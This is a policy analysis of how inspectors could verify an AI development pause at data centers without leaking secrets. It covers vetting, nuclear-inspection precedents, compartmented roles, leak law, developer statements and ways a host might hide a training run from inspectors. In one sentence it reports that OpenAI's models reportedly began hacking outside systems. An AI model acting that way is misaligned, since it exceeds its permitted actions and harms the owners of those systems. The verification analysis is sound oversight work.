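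A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust someone with classified information, which it has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. In the United States, the applicant fills in a long form about relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past conduct. Investigators compare the answers with records and interview people who know the applicant, and some agencies add a polygraph test. Officials called adjudicators then decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, its agencies look for qualities including loyalty to the United States, and rule out people who have conflicting foreign allegiances or could be blackmailed.

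After that, clearance holders undergo continuous vetting, in which computers search official and financial records for new problems and alert security staff. Previously, the government reinvestigated people every five years or so. To see a particular file, a person needs both a valid clearance and a "need-to-know", a job-related reason for seeing that information.

Vetting is slow. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported in September 2026 that contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. Secret clearance, a lower level, took an average of 197 days. Intelligence agencies quote nine to twelve months for their own recruits.

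These averages include some very slow cases. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that the fastest 90% of the most demanding investigations took an average of 60 days. The 97-day average doesn't cover quite the same people, but if it did, the slowest tenth would average (97 − 0.9 × 60) / 0.1, or 430 days. Many AI specialists have relatives abroad or have worked in several countries, so they would probably be among the slower cases.

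Older figures are less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it examined were inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more. Much of the data agencies reported between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was. In 2026, GAO reported that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance had increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

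An inspectorate that had to start quickly could let new inspectors begin work after a preliminary vetting decision. They could start with seals and deliveries, and handle records only after the final decision. The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from incomplete returns, that about 80 percent of federal workers in vetting can start on a preliminary decision. The inspectorate could also borrow people who already hold clearances, since the Pentagon needs only about two days to accept someone it has vetted for another post. But many of these people come from the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and a foreign host that remembered the UN inspections in Iraq would not welcome them.

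A clearance also can't show that someone will stay loyal. Screening a large group for a few spies produces many mistakes. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined giving a fairly accurate test to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

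Someone also has to act on what the checks find. Between April and June 2026, the number of continuous-vetting cases waiting for investigators rose from 9,000 to 27,000. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complain that they get no reliable timetable for these cases, and some of the people involved still work in trusted positions. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a similar finding by an inspector general, though the department denied that the employees had gone years without appropriate vetting.

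### Why most AI secrets are not classified

Clearances control access to government secrets, but most AI secrets belong to companies. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, the US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Officials must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security, and they may not classify information to restrain competition. A training method that a developer paid for itself normally fails the ownership test, even if it might be useful to a foreign army, but a model that the developer builds under a military contract could pass.

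American law restricts the disclosure of privately produced information in a few fields. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design, whoever produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid inventors to disclose what they describe in a patent application. Congress could pass a similar law for model weights or training methods.

Under such a law, everyone with access would need a clearance, and the government would have to approve a developer's buildings and computer systems. Non-citizens can't normally get an American clearance, and the limited permission open to them is rare, so the developer would have to move many of its researchers to other work. People who leaked information could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years in prison for each of its most common charges. Officials, rather than the company, would decide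 which foreign governments could learn its methods.

If the host government classified code and logs, foreign inspectors would need its permission to read them, and it would seldom give that permission to a rival. Inspectors who see only cables, seals and hashes might not need permission, unless officials classified those too. Classification would therefore strengthen the case for having sealed machines, rather than inspectors, examine code and weights. A government hiding a training run could also use classification as a lawful reason to keep inspectors out.

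Governments can strengthen protection without classifying anything. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and the government's AI standards center agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A state could also vet its own inspectors to clearance standards while leaving the information unclassified. Export law would still be an obstacle for foreign inspectors, because American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. A pause agreement would need to include a license or exemption for whatever inspectors have to see.

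### Inspectors whom the host cannot clear

The US and China can't clear each other's officials in the usual way. The security clearance process tests loyalty to the host country, but an inspector from a rival state owes loyalty to their own. The host also can't interview the inspector's neighbors or search police records in the inspector's home country. Nuclear inspections deal with this by restricting what inspectors can do and giving the host a say in who comes.

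The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to obtain a state's consent before assigning an inspector there. If the state objects to an inspector, the agency must propose another. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's board can consider the matter. To further guard against abuse, the Chemical Weapons Convention bars a state from seeking to remove individual members of an inspection team once it has notice of the inspection.

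A host can seriously damage inspections by lawfully refusing inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country, according to Rafael Grossi, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Grossi condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permitted it. An AI agreement could limit how many inspectors a host may refuse without giving a reason. If a site needs 15 inspectors and the inspectorate offers 30 names, for example, the host could strike out ten and leave 20 to choose from. But the host's intelligence service would also receive all 30 names to research, so the inspectorate should send few more than it needs.

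Escorts can also help protect secrets. The model agreement lets a state accompany inspectors, "provided that inspectors shall not thereby be delayed or otherwise impeded". It also requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". An escort can stop an inspector from photographing a screen or wandering into a research office, but not from remembering what they saw. An agreement for data centers should state how many minutes the host has to provide an escort and open a door. Inspectors could record every delay, since repeated delays at one room might be informative.

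Mixed-nationality pairs are better at preventing false reports than at preventing leaks. Suppose two rival states each supply ten inspectors and the host has secretly bribed one in each group. An inspector working alone has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, but in a random pair with one member from each state, the chance that both are corrupt is only 1 percent. This makes false reports about a seal much harder to arrange. A leak, however, takes only one disloyal inspector. If one in each group would leak secrets, the chance that a pair includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Pairs are therefore well suited to checking seals and cables, but less suited to reading sensitive documents.

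Measuring devices have to satisfy both sides too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors bring approved equipment and the host may examine it on arrival. A data center could adopt the same rule. The host could supply anything that doesn't affect the result, such as paper, flashlights and protective clothing.

Inspectors also need a room where they can talk and keep notes. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires power plants to give resident inspectors a rent-free office with visual and acoustic privacy, and suggests a size of 250 square feet. The plant supplies heat and electricity, and the NRC supplies furniture and communications equipment.

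A host would probably accept such an office for a rival's inspectors, but not the communications equipment. The office could have no outside line and two seals on the door, the host's and the inspectors', so that neither could enter alone unnoticed. Notes would stay inside, and reports would leave on a fixed form that the host could check for extra content. The office should also be well away from the data hall, because a private room next to it would be a good place to hide a radio receiver.

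### A compartment plan for one site

The example site has 7,200 chips in 100 racks, and its owner says that it serves one model and trains nothing. Three inspectors could divide the work there so that none of them learns how the whole site operates.

| Inspector | Sees | Does not see | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, serial numbers, cables, seals, deliveries | Power data, job records, code | Forbidden work on declared chips |
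| Power | Site meter and alarms from the on-site monitor | The hall, its layout, job records | A false declaration of how many chips are busy |
| Records | Time, rack and replay result of each sampled job, in a closed room | The hall, power data, unsampled jobs | Work that never enters the records |

The hardware inspector learns the site's layout but not how heavily the company uses it, while the power inspector learns how busy the site is but not which equipment it has. The records inspector works beside the machines that read the weights and prompts, but sees only their verdicts and a few labels. Without those machines, this inspector might have to read logs or even code, and the host would need to guard this post far more closely than the other two. Each compartment should have its own list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues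 recommend for company staff at their third security level and above.

Dividing information among the inspectors can also hide cheating. Suppose the records show that half the chips are switched off every night. At one kilowatt per chip, the site should draw about 3.6 megawatts, but it draws 7.2. The power inspector sees a steady reading and has no records to compare it with. The hardware inspector finds every chip in place. The records inspector finds that all the sampled jobs replay correctly, because the unrecorded night jobs aren't among them.

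Smaller signs are even easier to overlook. A technician might repair rack 40 every Thursday, while the site's power dips briefly at the same hour and the sampled records never include a Thursday job from that rack. An inspector who saw only one of these facts could reasonably ignore it, but together they suggest that somebody is disconnecting the rack to use it for something else.

A computer on the site could compare the three views without showing them to anyone. Each inspector would enter a few standard items, such as the chip count, the energy used, the declared chip-hours, and the time and place of anything odd. The computer would report only whether the entries matched. It would catch the false night-time declaration, but probably not a small hidden job, because the energy needed for the same computation varies so much.

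Inspectors would also have to record minor oddities, because at a site divided into compartments, trends in them may be the only visible sign of cheating. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, by contrast, requires managers to ensure that inspectors do not track minor issues or look for trends in them.

If the computer finds a mismatch, someone has to examine the evidence from all three compartments. The parties could appoint a mixed pair in advance to do this, with access only to evidence from the disputed hours. These two would learn more than anyone else in the inspectorate, so they should have the longest restrictions on later work.

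No inspector should cover two competing developers, and the same has to apply to supervisors. If one official at headquarters reads detailed reports from both companies, using separate inspectors does little to protect either company's secrets. Each developer would need its own supervisor, who would pass only verdicts to anyone higher up.

Restricting each inspector to one developer takes a lot of people. A post staffed around the clock requires 168 hours of work a week, which takes about five full-time employees after allowing for leave and illness. If two inspectors watch the hardware at all hours and four more do the other jobs by day, one site needs about 14 inspectors. Five developers with one site each would need 70, and none of them could fill in at a competitor's site. By comparison, the NRC promises at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant.

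### Rotation and money at the nuclear regulator

The NRC's resident inspectors work for the same government that licenses the plants, so they get far more freedom than a foreign inspector could expect. They have "immediate unfettered access" on the same terms as regular employees, subject to identification and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The NRC's rotation and financial rules are mainly meant to keep inspectors impartial, but some of these rules would also make inspectors harder to recruit as spies.

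The NRC started the program in 1978 and for years limited inspectors to five years at a site. It reported that this limit seemed to have helped keep them objective, but it was already planning to try seven years (NRC 1997). In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten years because the agency was struggling to fill the posts (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Commissioner Hanson explained that inspectors have to live near their plants, so compulsory moves make the job hard to staff (Hanson 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not objectivity.

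AI inspectors should probably have shorter tours, since every year on site gives them more to remember and foreign intelligence services more time to approach them. But with two-year tours, a team of 14 would need seven replacements a year. If each clearance took 243 days, four or five candidates would always be in vetting.

The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) adds rules for inspectors at the most sensitive nuclear fuel plants. They normally can't return to a plant after their tour, even if they have worked elsewhere in between. They must spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting at unpredictable times late at night, on weekends or on holidays. They also spend at least one week a year at another site to keep a fresh perspective. For that week, an inspector at an AI data center could visit only another site of the same developer or a test facility without real secrets.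 Rotating inspectors through the three compartments would be a mistake, because after three postings they would know the whole site.

The *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994) bar inspectors and other covered employees, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning securities of companies on a published list. New employees have 90 days to sell. The NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions* confirms that the ban covers senior staff and lower-ranking employees in listed regulatory posts.

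The ban extends to energy and utility funds with more than 25 percent of their assets in listed companies. If the same threshold were applied to AI, an ordinary retirement fund might exceed it, because chipmakers and cloud companies make up so much of the American stock market. An AI inspectorate could exempt broad index funds while banning direct holdings and stakes in private developers.

NRC employees also need written permission for paid work, including teaching and speaking, with nuclear companies, their trade associations, and certain suppliers and law firms. The list doesn't include foreign universities, which allegedly offered John Rogers professorships, so AI inspectors should need permission for any paid outside role. Under NRC ethics guidance, an inspector's impartiality is also open to question if they worked for the inspected company within the past year. The same standard for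 AI inspectors would temporarily keep many of the best-qualified candidates from inspecting the companies they know best.

### What the law can do about a leak

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learned through their work, unless the law authorizes it. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the act, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses a trade secret after promising confidentiality. Both rulings help companies more when an agency publishes a document than when an inspector secretly sells one.

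Other laws cover the sale of secrets. The Economic Espionage Act allows up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets and up to 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Since 2016, companies have also been able to sue thieves in federal court. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't generally cover foreign inspectors, and international officials usually have immunity for their official acts. Selling secrets is not an official act, but the inspectorate might have to waive immunity before a court could rule on that, and the inspector could have returned home by then.

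The EU AI Act allows regulators more access to AI models than American law does. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) began on August 2, 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating serious risks. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through software interfaces or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other matters, such as the deadlines for high-risk systems.

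Neither article provides for inspectors who live beside a data center. The act also largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer caught training a new model during a pause could therefore argue that the act did not yet apply.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025, requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must secure it against intruders. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality arrangements, though developers may not want their information shared this way.

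Unlike the chemical weapons inspectorate, the EU is also liable for damage its staff cause. In 1985 its Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, an informant whose former employer had identified him from documents the Commission handed over. A developer could bring a similar claim over a leaked method, but would have to prove where the leak came from.

Limits on later employment are often weaker than they sound. US ethics law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on specific matters they handled, but it doesn't stop them from working for the company. Bank regulation is stricter. A senior examiner who was in charge of examining a bank for at least two of their last 12 months on the job can't accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving. Violators risk a fine of up to $250,000 and an industry ban of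 up to five years.

For AI inspectors, the ban would have to cover the inspected developer's competitors too, and a year may be too short when a pause keeps old methods valuable. If the government used private auditors in California, it would need to put the ban into law, because courts there generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. If seven inspectors left a site each year and each received full pay during a two-year ban, the inspectorate would be paying as many former inspectors as serving ones at that site.

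### Punishing a leak that nobody can reverse

A court can order a thief to return a drive and forbid a company to use its contents, but it can't make researchers at a foreign laboratory forget a method. By the earlier estimate, a year's worth of a leading developer's methods could save a covert project 17,000 to 21,000 chips, worth $510 million to $630 million at an assumed $30,000 per chip. A buyer could offer an inspector far more than any fine, and no individual could repay the developer's loss.

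Prison is a stronger threat if investigators can find the culprit. With a 2 percent chance of conviction, a 15-year sentence averages less than four months per leak. Conviction is probably more likely for someone who copies files, which computers and cameras can record, than for someone who explains an idea over dinner. It is especially hard to prove that an idea was leaked because researchers often discover similar methods independently, which is legal. Penalties should therefore protect weights and documents better than ideas. They should also be better at deterring inspectors who hope for a career in the host's country than intelligence officers who expect a promotion at home.

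An agreement could also punish the state that sent the inspector, by suspending its right to nominate others or by taking compensation from a deposit. But a host could then invent a leak to get rid of inspectors who were close to finding a violation. To guard against this, independent judges could suspend an inspector on reasonable suspicion, with a replacement from the same country taking over the post, but require much stronger proof before penalizing the state.

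Confidentiality rules must also let inspectors report what they find. *Research Restriction Verification*, an article of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, would place auditors in high-risk organizations and keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible" in reports to the treaty's council. An inspector who discovers a hidden training run may have to reveal some of the developer's methods to prove it. The agreement should name a few people who may hear the full account, and protect the inspector from prosecution for giving it. Otherwise, a developer could use trade-secret law to threaten an inspector who reported its violation.

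## Public statements and negotiations: security objections and the access they leave

Inspectors will get only the access that developers and governments agree to give them, and negotiations over that access have barely begun. By December 2026, both had issued petitions, accords and policy papers about slowing AI development and overseeing the companies behind it. These documents show what a party is willing to promise in public, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat an inspector, because supporting oversight is easy until somebody asks to enter a particular room. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's president signed a safety accord at the White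 House the same day.

Silence is no better a guide. A company that publishes a policy paper without mentioning resident inspectors has neither accepted nor rejected them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. They wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the commentator Zvi's blog, thezvi, reprints the full statement, which is only a few sentences long and contains nothing about inspectors, data centers or verification.

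Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies and that OpenAI helped shape its wording. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools, while Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself. Neither company offered access in its endorsement. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the government to hold the tools and make the decisions so that no single company does.

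Most of the signatories spoke only for themselves. According to an early count quoted by thezvi, they made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's, though many were senior. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the comments that seventy of them left on the website. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI came closest to addressing inspection, writing that oversight must be verifiable and cover private as well as public development "while protecting sensitive data". Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wanted "verifiable evaluations" and warned that nobody could safely invent a system for pacing in the middle of a crisis. Neither explained who would do the verification or what they would see.

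Outside experts interpreted the statement as a request for neutral, government-backed rules and some way to verify that everyone is following them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said the companies want this because none can credibly slow down alone. A policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories said they did not want a pause. A restriction milder than a pause can be harder for inspectors to check.

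IFP, for example, proposes that "pacing" should mean moving chips and staff away from the riskiest automated research and toward serving customers or making AI safer. The chips would keep running, and safety research may use the same software and even the same models as dangerous research, so a verifier would probably have to examine individual jobs. The companies' preferred kind of slowdown may therefore require the access they most object to.

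In September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California made a more definite request. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework immediately and make it "independently verifiable by third parties". They, too, did not say who these third parties would be or whether the third parties would enter a data center.

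### The White House accord and its auditors

The companies' next joint commitment came on September 29, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for instance for hacking ability and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
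2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted, however, that lawmakers might one day make the steps compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu.

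An auditor under the accord has a different job from a pause inspector. The auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The auditor could do much of this from test results, written procedures and interviews, and would not need to count chips or trace cables. A company whose safety controls worked could pass the audit however large a model it was training.

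The published accounts of the accord do not specify what access auditors would have to buildings, logs, code or weights. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the problem is real. An evaluator could agree to examine only a few controls and report that they work, and customers might take the report as approval of the whole system.

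Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that under dates the companies set in early December, each will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. Some auditors may therefore sign contracts a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist. The audits have no completion deadline. Unless the companies and the government agree on common terms, each auditor's access will depend on its contract with the company paying for the audit. If published, those contracts will be better evidence than the accord of what developers are prepared to show outsiders.

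### What developers have asked for in audit rules

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) sets out a fuller position. It supports a federal law under which large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. Organizations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would also periodically assess the most advanced developers. They would examine progress toward AI that improves itself, the use of powerful models inside the company, and the security of the models. The assessors would give their findings to CAISI, which would advise the government.

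That is much more than the accord promises, and it would give the government some of the information it needs to decide whether to slow development. But the paper's proposals on audits and assessments do not include stationing anyone at a data center. OpenAI would let companies redact their public reports to protect security and trade secrets. It does not say that companies could withhold the same material from assessors, but it refers to sharing "appropriate" measurements without specifying who decides which ones qualify.

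Google has stated the security objection to disclosure more directly. In a March 2025 filing on the White House's planned AI strategy, it urged the government to oppose rules that would force companies to reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy their products, or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. That July, Google agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the riskiest models bring in outside evaluators in some circumstances. In announcing the decision, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

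Both of Google's statements were about disclosure rules in general. They should not be read as a refusal to admit a resident inspector, who would report to a verifier under a duty of confidentiality. Nor should OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual outside audits. The company mainly argued that the federal government, not a state, should regulate frontier models. In Europe, the Commission can already request access to a model under the AI Act, even if the developer objects.

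Other leaders of AI companies have focused on testing finished models. According to Axios, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body that would test models before release, while Amodei called for mandatory safety tests. Such tests could identify a dangerous model but would not show whether a company was still training another.

### A draft treaty that accepts some leaks

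MIRI, which wants an international halt, has been much more explicit about inspectors. In 2025 its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could reduce the number of inspections.

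Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the treaty's drawbacks, along with the loss of the American lead in AI. They consider both worth accepting because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. Someone who puts that risk much lower could reasonably reject the treaty. The researchers also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

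A leak would hurt the treaty as well as the company. Sixteen chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent efficiency, need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues also cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a leak of one year's secret methods would let an unmonitored group of 16 chips do in about 20 months work that would otherwise take five years. The drafters therefore also want to ban research that would make the thresholds obsolete, and they have to care what information inspectors take away.

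One proposal would limit the secrets that inspectors learn. For permitted training runs, inspectors would check that the developer used only approved methods, for instance from a list. If the list is public, an inspector who finds a match learns nothing that a competitor doesn't already know. An unfamiliar method could be a valuable secret, but it would also suggest that the developer had been doing forbidden research. The proposal works only if developers are willing to forgo using their best unpublished methods in the permitted runs.

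### Four objections and the replies to them

Developers and governments have good reasons to worry about inspectors, whether or not they have voiced them. The most obvious is that an inspector could steal trade secrets or model weights. The best-protected sites would rely on keeping nearly everyone out, but the developer doesn't choose the inspector and may be unable to dismiss them. If the inspector turned out to be a spy, the developer would bear the whole loss, while everyone would share the benefits of the pause.

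The reply to these objections is that a pause inspector can work without seeing weights or code if sealed machines do the checking. Before the current designs existed, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar compromise for audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that auditors who can only query a model miss problems they could find by examining its weights and training records. To keep that deeper access safe, they suggested restricted software interfaces, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and legal duties of confidentiality. An auditor in such a room can study weights without taking a copy home, but could still remember a training method. Pause inspectors should need less access than these auditors, so the same precautions should protect developers better. Inspectors would still learn the guards' routines, but an agreement could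 compensate a developer for proven losses.

Exposure to rivals is harder to prevent, because competitors can use even small facts. An inspectorate that covers every developer will know who has the most chips, whose service is running at full capacity, and who has just begun a permitted training run. Even if inspectors see the same things everywhere, the company with the best methods has the most to lose. Competition law might also forbid the companies to exchange such facts. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who signed "Pacing the Frontier", named antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination in a comment that akrolsmir copied.

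If each inspector covers one developer and passes on only verdicts, competitors receive nothing they could use to fix prices or copy a product. The leading company would still be more exposed than the others, but it has more to gain from a pause that works, since its rivals must stop training too. This argument is weaker if rivals can still catch up through research during the pause.

A government could object that inspections would make the country lose its lead. The United States might see a Chinese inspector in an American data center as helping its main competitor, and China could see an American inspector the same way. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that lead consisted entirely of better methods and all of them leaked, China could train an equally good model with less computing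 power. Assuming training efficiency triples each year, six months of progress is a factor of √3, or about 1.7, so China would need about 58 percent as much computing power as before.

During a working pause, neither side may use that advantage in a large training run, and each has inspectors in the other's buildings. The leak would matter most if the pause collapsed, because the race would restart with a smaller lead or none. The objection is therefore strongest against a short or fragile pause, and governments could partly answer it by protecting methods more strictly than facts about the site. They also need to consider how much of the lead they would keep even without inspectors. In July 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model that Axios described as reaching frontier-level performance, and let anyone download the weights.

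The last objection is that inspectors could expose customers' secrets. Developers have promised confidentiality to hospitals, law firms and perhaps armed forces, and they can't waive their customers' rights for the sake of a pause. A developer might be held responsible for a leak that an inspector caused. Under European data protection law, the most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Customers could also leave if they heard that foreign officials were in the building, even if nothing leaked.

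Even if no inspector reads prompts and answers, the site has to store them and replay samples. Better engineering can't settle who is responsible if that goes wrong, so governments would have to give the checks a clear legal basis and decide how to share the liability before inspections began. They could also let the host put its most sensitive customers on separate racks without the fast links that large training runs need. Inspectors could check the cables and traffic of those racks without reading the content.

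### How an objection narrows access

Negotiators who accept a security objection usually keep inspections and look for a concession that protects the secret. Each concession can seem reasonable. The drug industry's objections to biological weapons inspections, for example, helped produce a draft that critics could dismiss as too weak. The table lists four concessions a data center might request, with versions that would be harder to abuse.

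| Concession | Legitimate reason | What a cheater gains | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded halls | Some racks hold secret hardware or military work | A place to hide the forbidden run | Check the excluded racks in another way |
| Advance notice | Staff need time to cover screens | Time to stop the run and delete files | Keep recording power and traffic during the notice period |
| Host-chosen samples | Some records contain customers' data | Control over what inspectors find | Let inspectors choose, and send sensitive samples to the sealed room |
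| Summaries in place of records | Full logs reveal training methods | The freedom to leave jobs out | Commit to the full records first, then check random entries by machine |

Excluding even a small part of a site can weaken an inspection more than one might expect. Suppose 50 of a data center's 1,000 racks are in violation of the rules and inspectors examine 60 at random. The chance that none of the 60 is in violation is (950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (891/941), or about 4 percent. The inspectors will therefore find at least one violation about 96 percent of the time, assuming they recognize a violation when they examine the rack.

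Suppose the host may exclude 100 racks for security reasons and puts all 50 offending racks among them. The inspectors can still visit 90 percent of the site, but they have no chance of finding a violation. They could examine all 900 remaining racks and truthfully report that every one complied.

Excluding racks weakens the inspection because the host chooses which ones. If the parties drew the 100 excluded racks by lot, the inspectors would still have a 96 percent chance, because a random sample of the remaining racks is also a random sample of the whole site. But a lottery can't guarantee that a particular rack holding a secret is excluded, so it won't satisfy a host with a genuine concern.

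A better solution is to let the host choose which racks to exclude and then check some of them by other means, such as measuring their power and outside traffic or replaying their work in the sealed room. Half of the excluded racks in this example break the rules, so a small sample is enough. If the inspectorate picks ten of the 100 at random and these checks are as reliable as an ordinary inspection, it will find a violation more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even if the checks catch only half of the violations in the sample, the chance of finding at least one is about 95 percent. Inspectors should therefore spend relatively more effort on the places they aren't allowed to enter.

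The same site might also get 24 hours' notice and permission to provide summaries. The inspectors would then have a list of jobs that the host wrote, for racks that the host selected, after it had a day to change what those racks were doing. More visits wouldn't help much, because each would have the same gaps. The parties should judge the concessions together by asking whether the remaining checks would catch a plausible way of cheating.

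Deadlines can narrow access even when no one raises a security objection. OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, but that developers may release them without penalty if CAISI runs out of time or staff. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but a similar rule in a pause would reward a host for arguing about equipment until the deadline passed. Disputed racks should therefore stay off until they are inspected, even if the inspection is late.

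### Telling a sound objection from a pretext

An honest host and a cheating one can refuse access in the same words. Their behavior afterward should differ, because the honest host wants to protect its secret and still show that it complies. The most useful test is whether the host proposes another way to answer the inspectors' question. A host that won't let inspectors read a job log might offer to replay a random sample of the jobs in the sealed room. A letter from its chief executive would not answer the question.

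A host's failure to offer an adequate alternative is evidence of cheating, but not proof. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of hosts are cheating, and that 80 percent of honest hosts but only 30 percent of cheaters offer an adequate alternative. Out of 1,000 hosts, 180 honest ones and 70 cheaters would fail to offer one, so the chance that such a host is cheating would be 70/250, or 28 percent. That is nearly three times the original 10 percent and justifies a closer look, but most of these hosts would still be honest, and some may have failed to offer an alternative because of poor legal advice.

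The timing of an objection also helps show whether it is sincere. If a developer lists a room as sensitive before inspections start, and the verifier approves another check for it, a later refusal to open the room should not be surprising. An objection raised an hour after the inspectors pick a rack is more suspicious. New secrets can arise, for instance when a new customer moves in, so the agreement should let a host add a room to the list, except while that room is being inspected.

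Inspectors can compare a refusal of access with how the host treats other visitors. A developer that lets cleaners, electricians and suppliers' technicians into a hall has a weak case for excluding an escorted inspector who carries no devices. The case is stronger if the inspector comes from a rival state or wants to open a cabinet that the cleaners never touch. A government that insists on seeing certain records at a rival's data center can also hardly argue that the same records are too dangerous to show at home.

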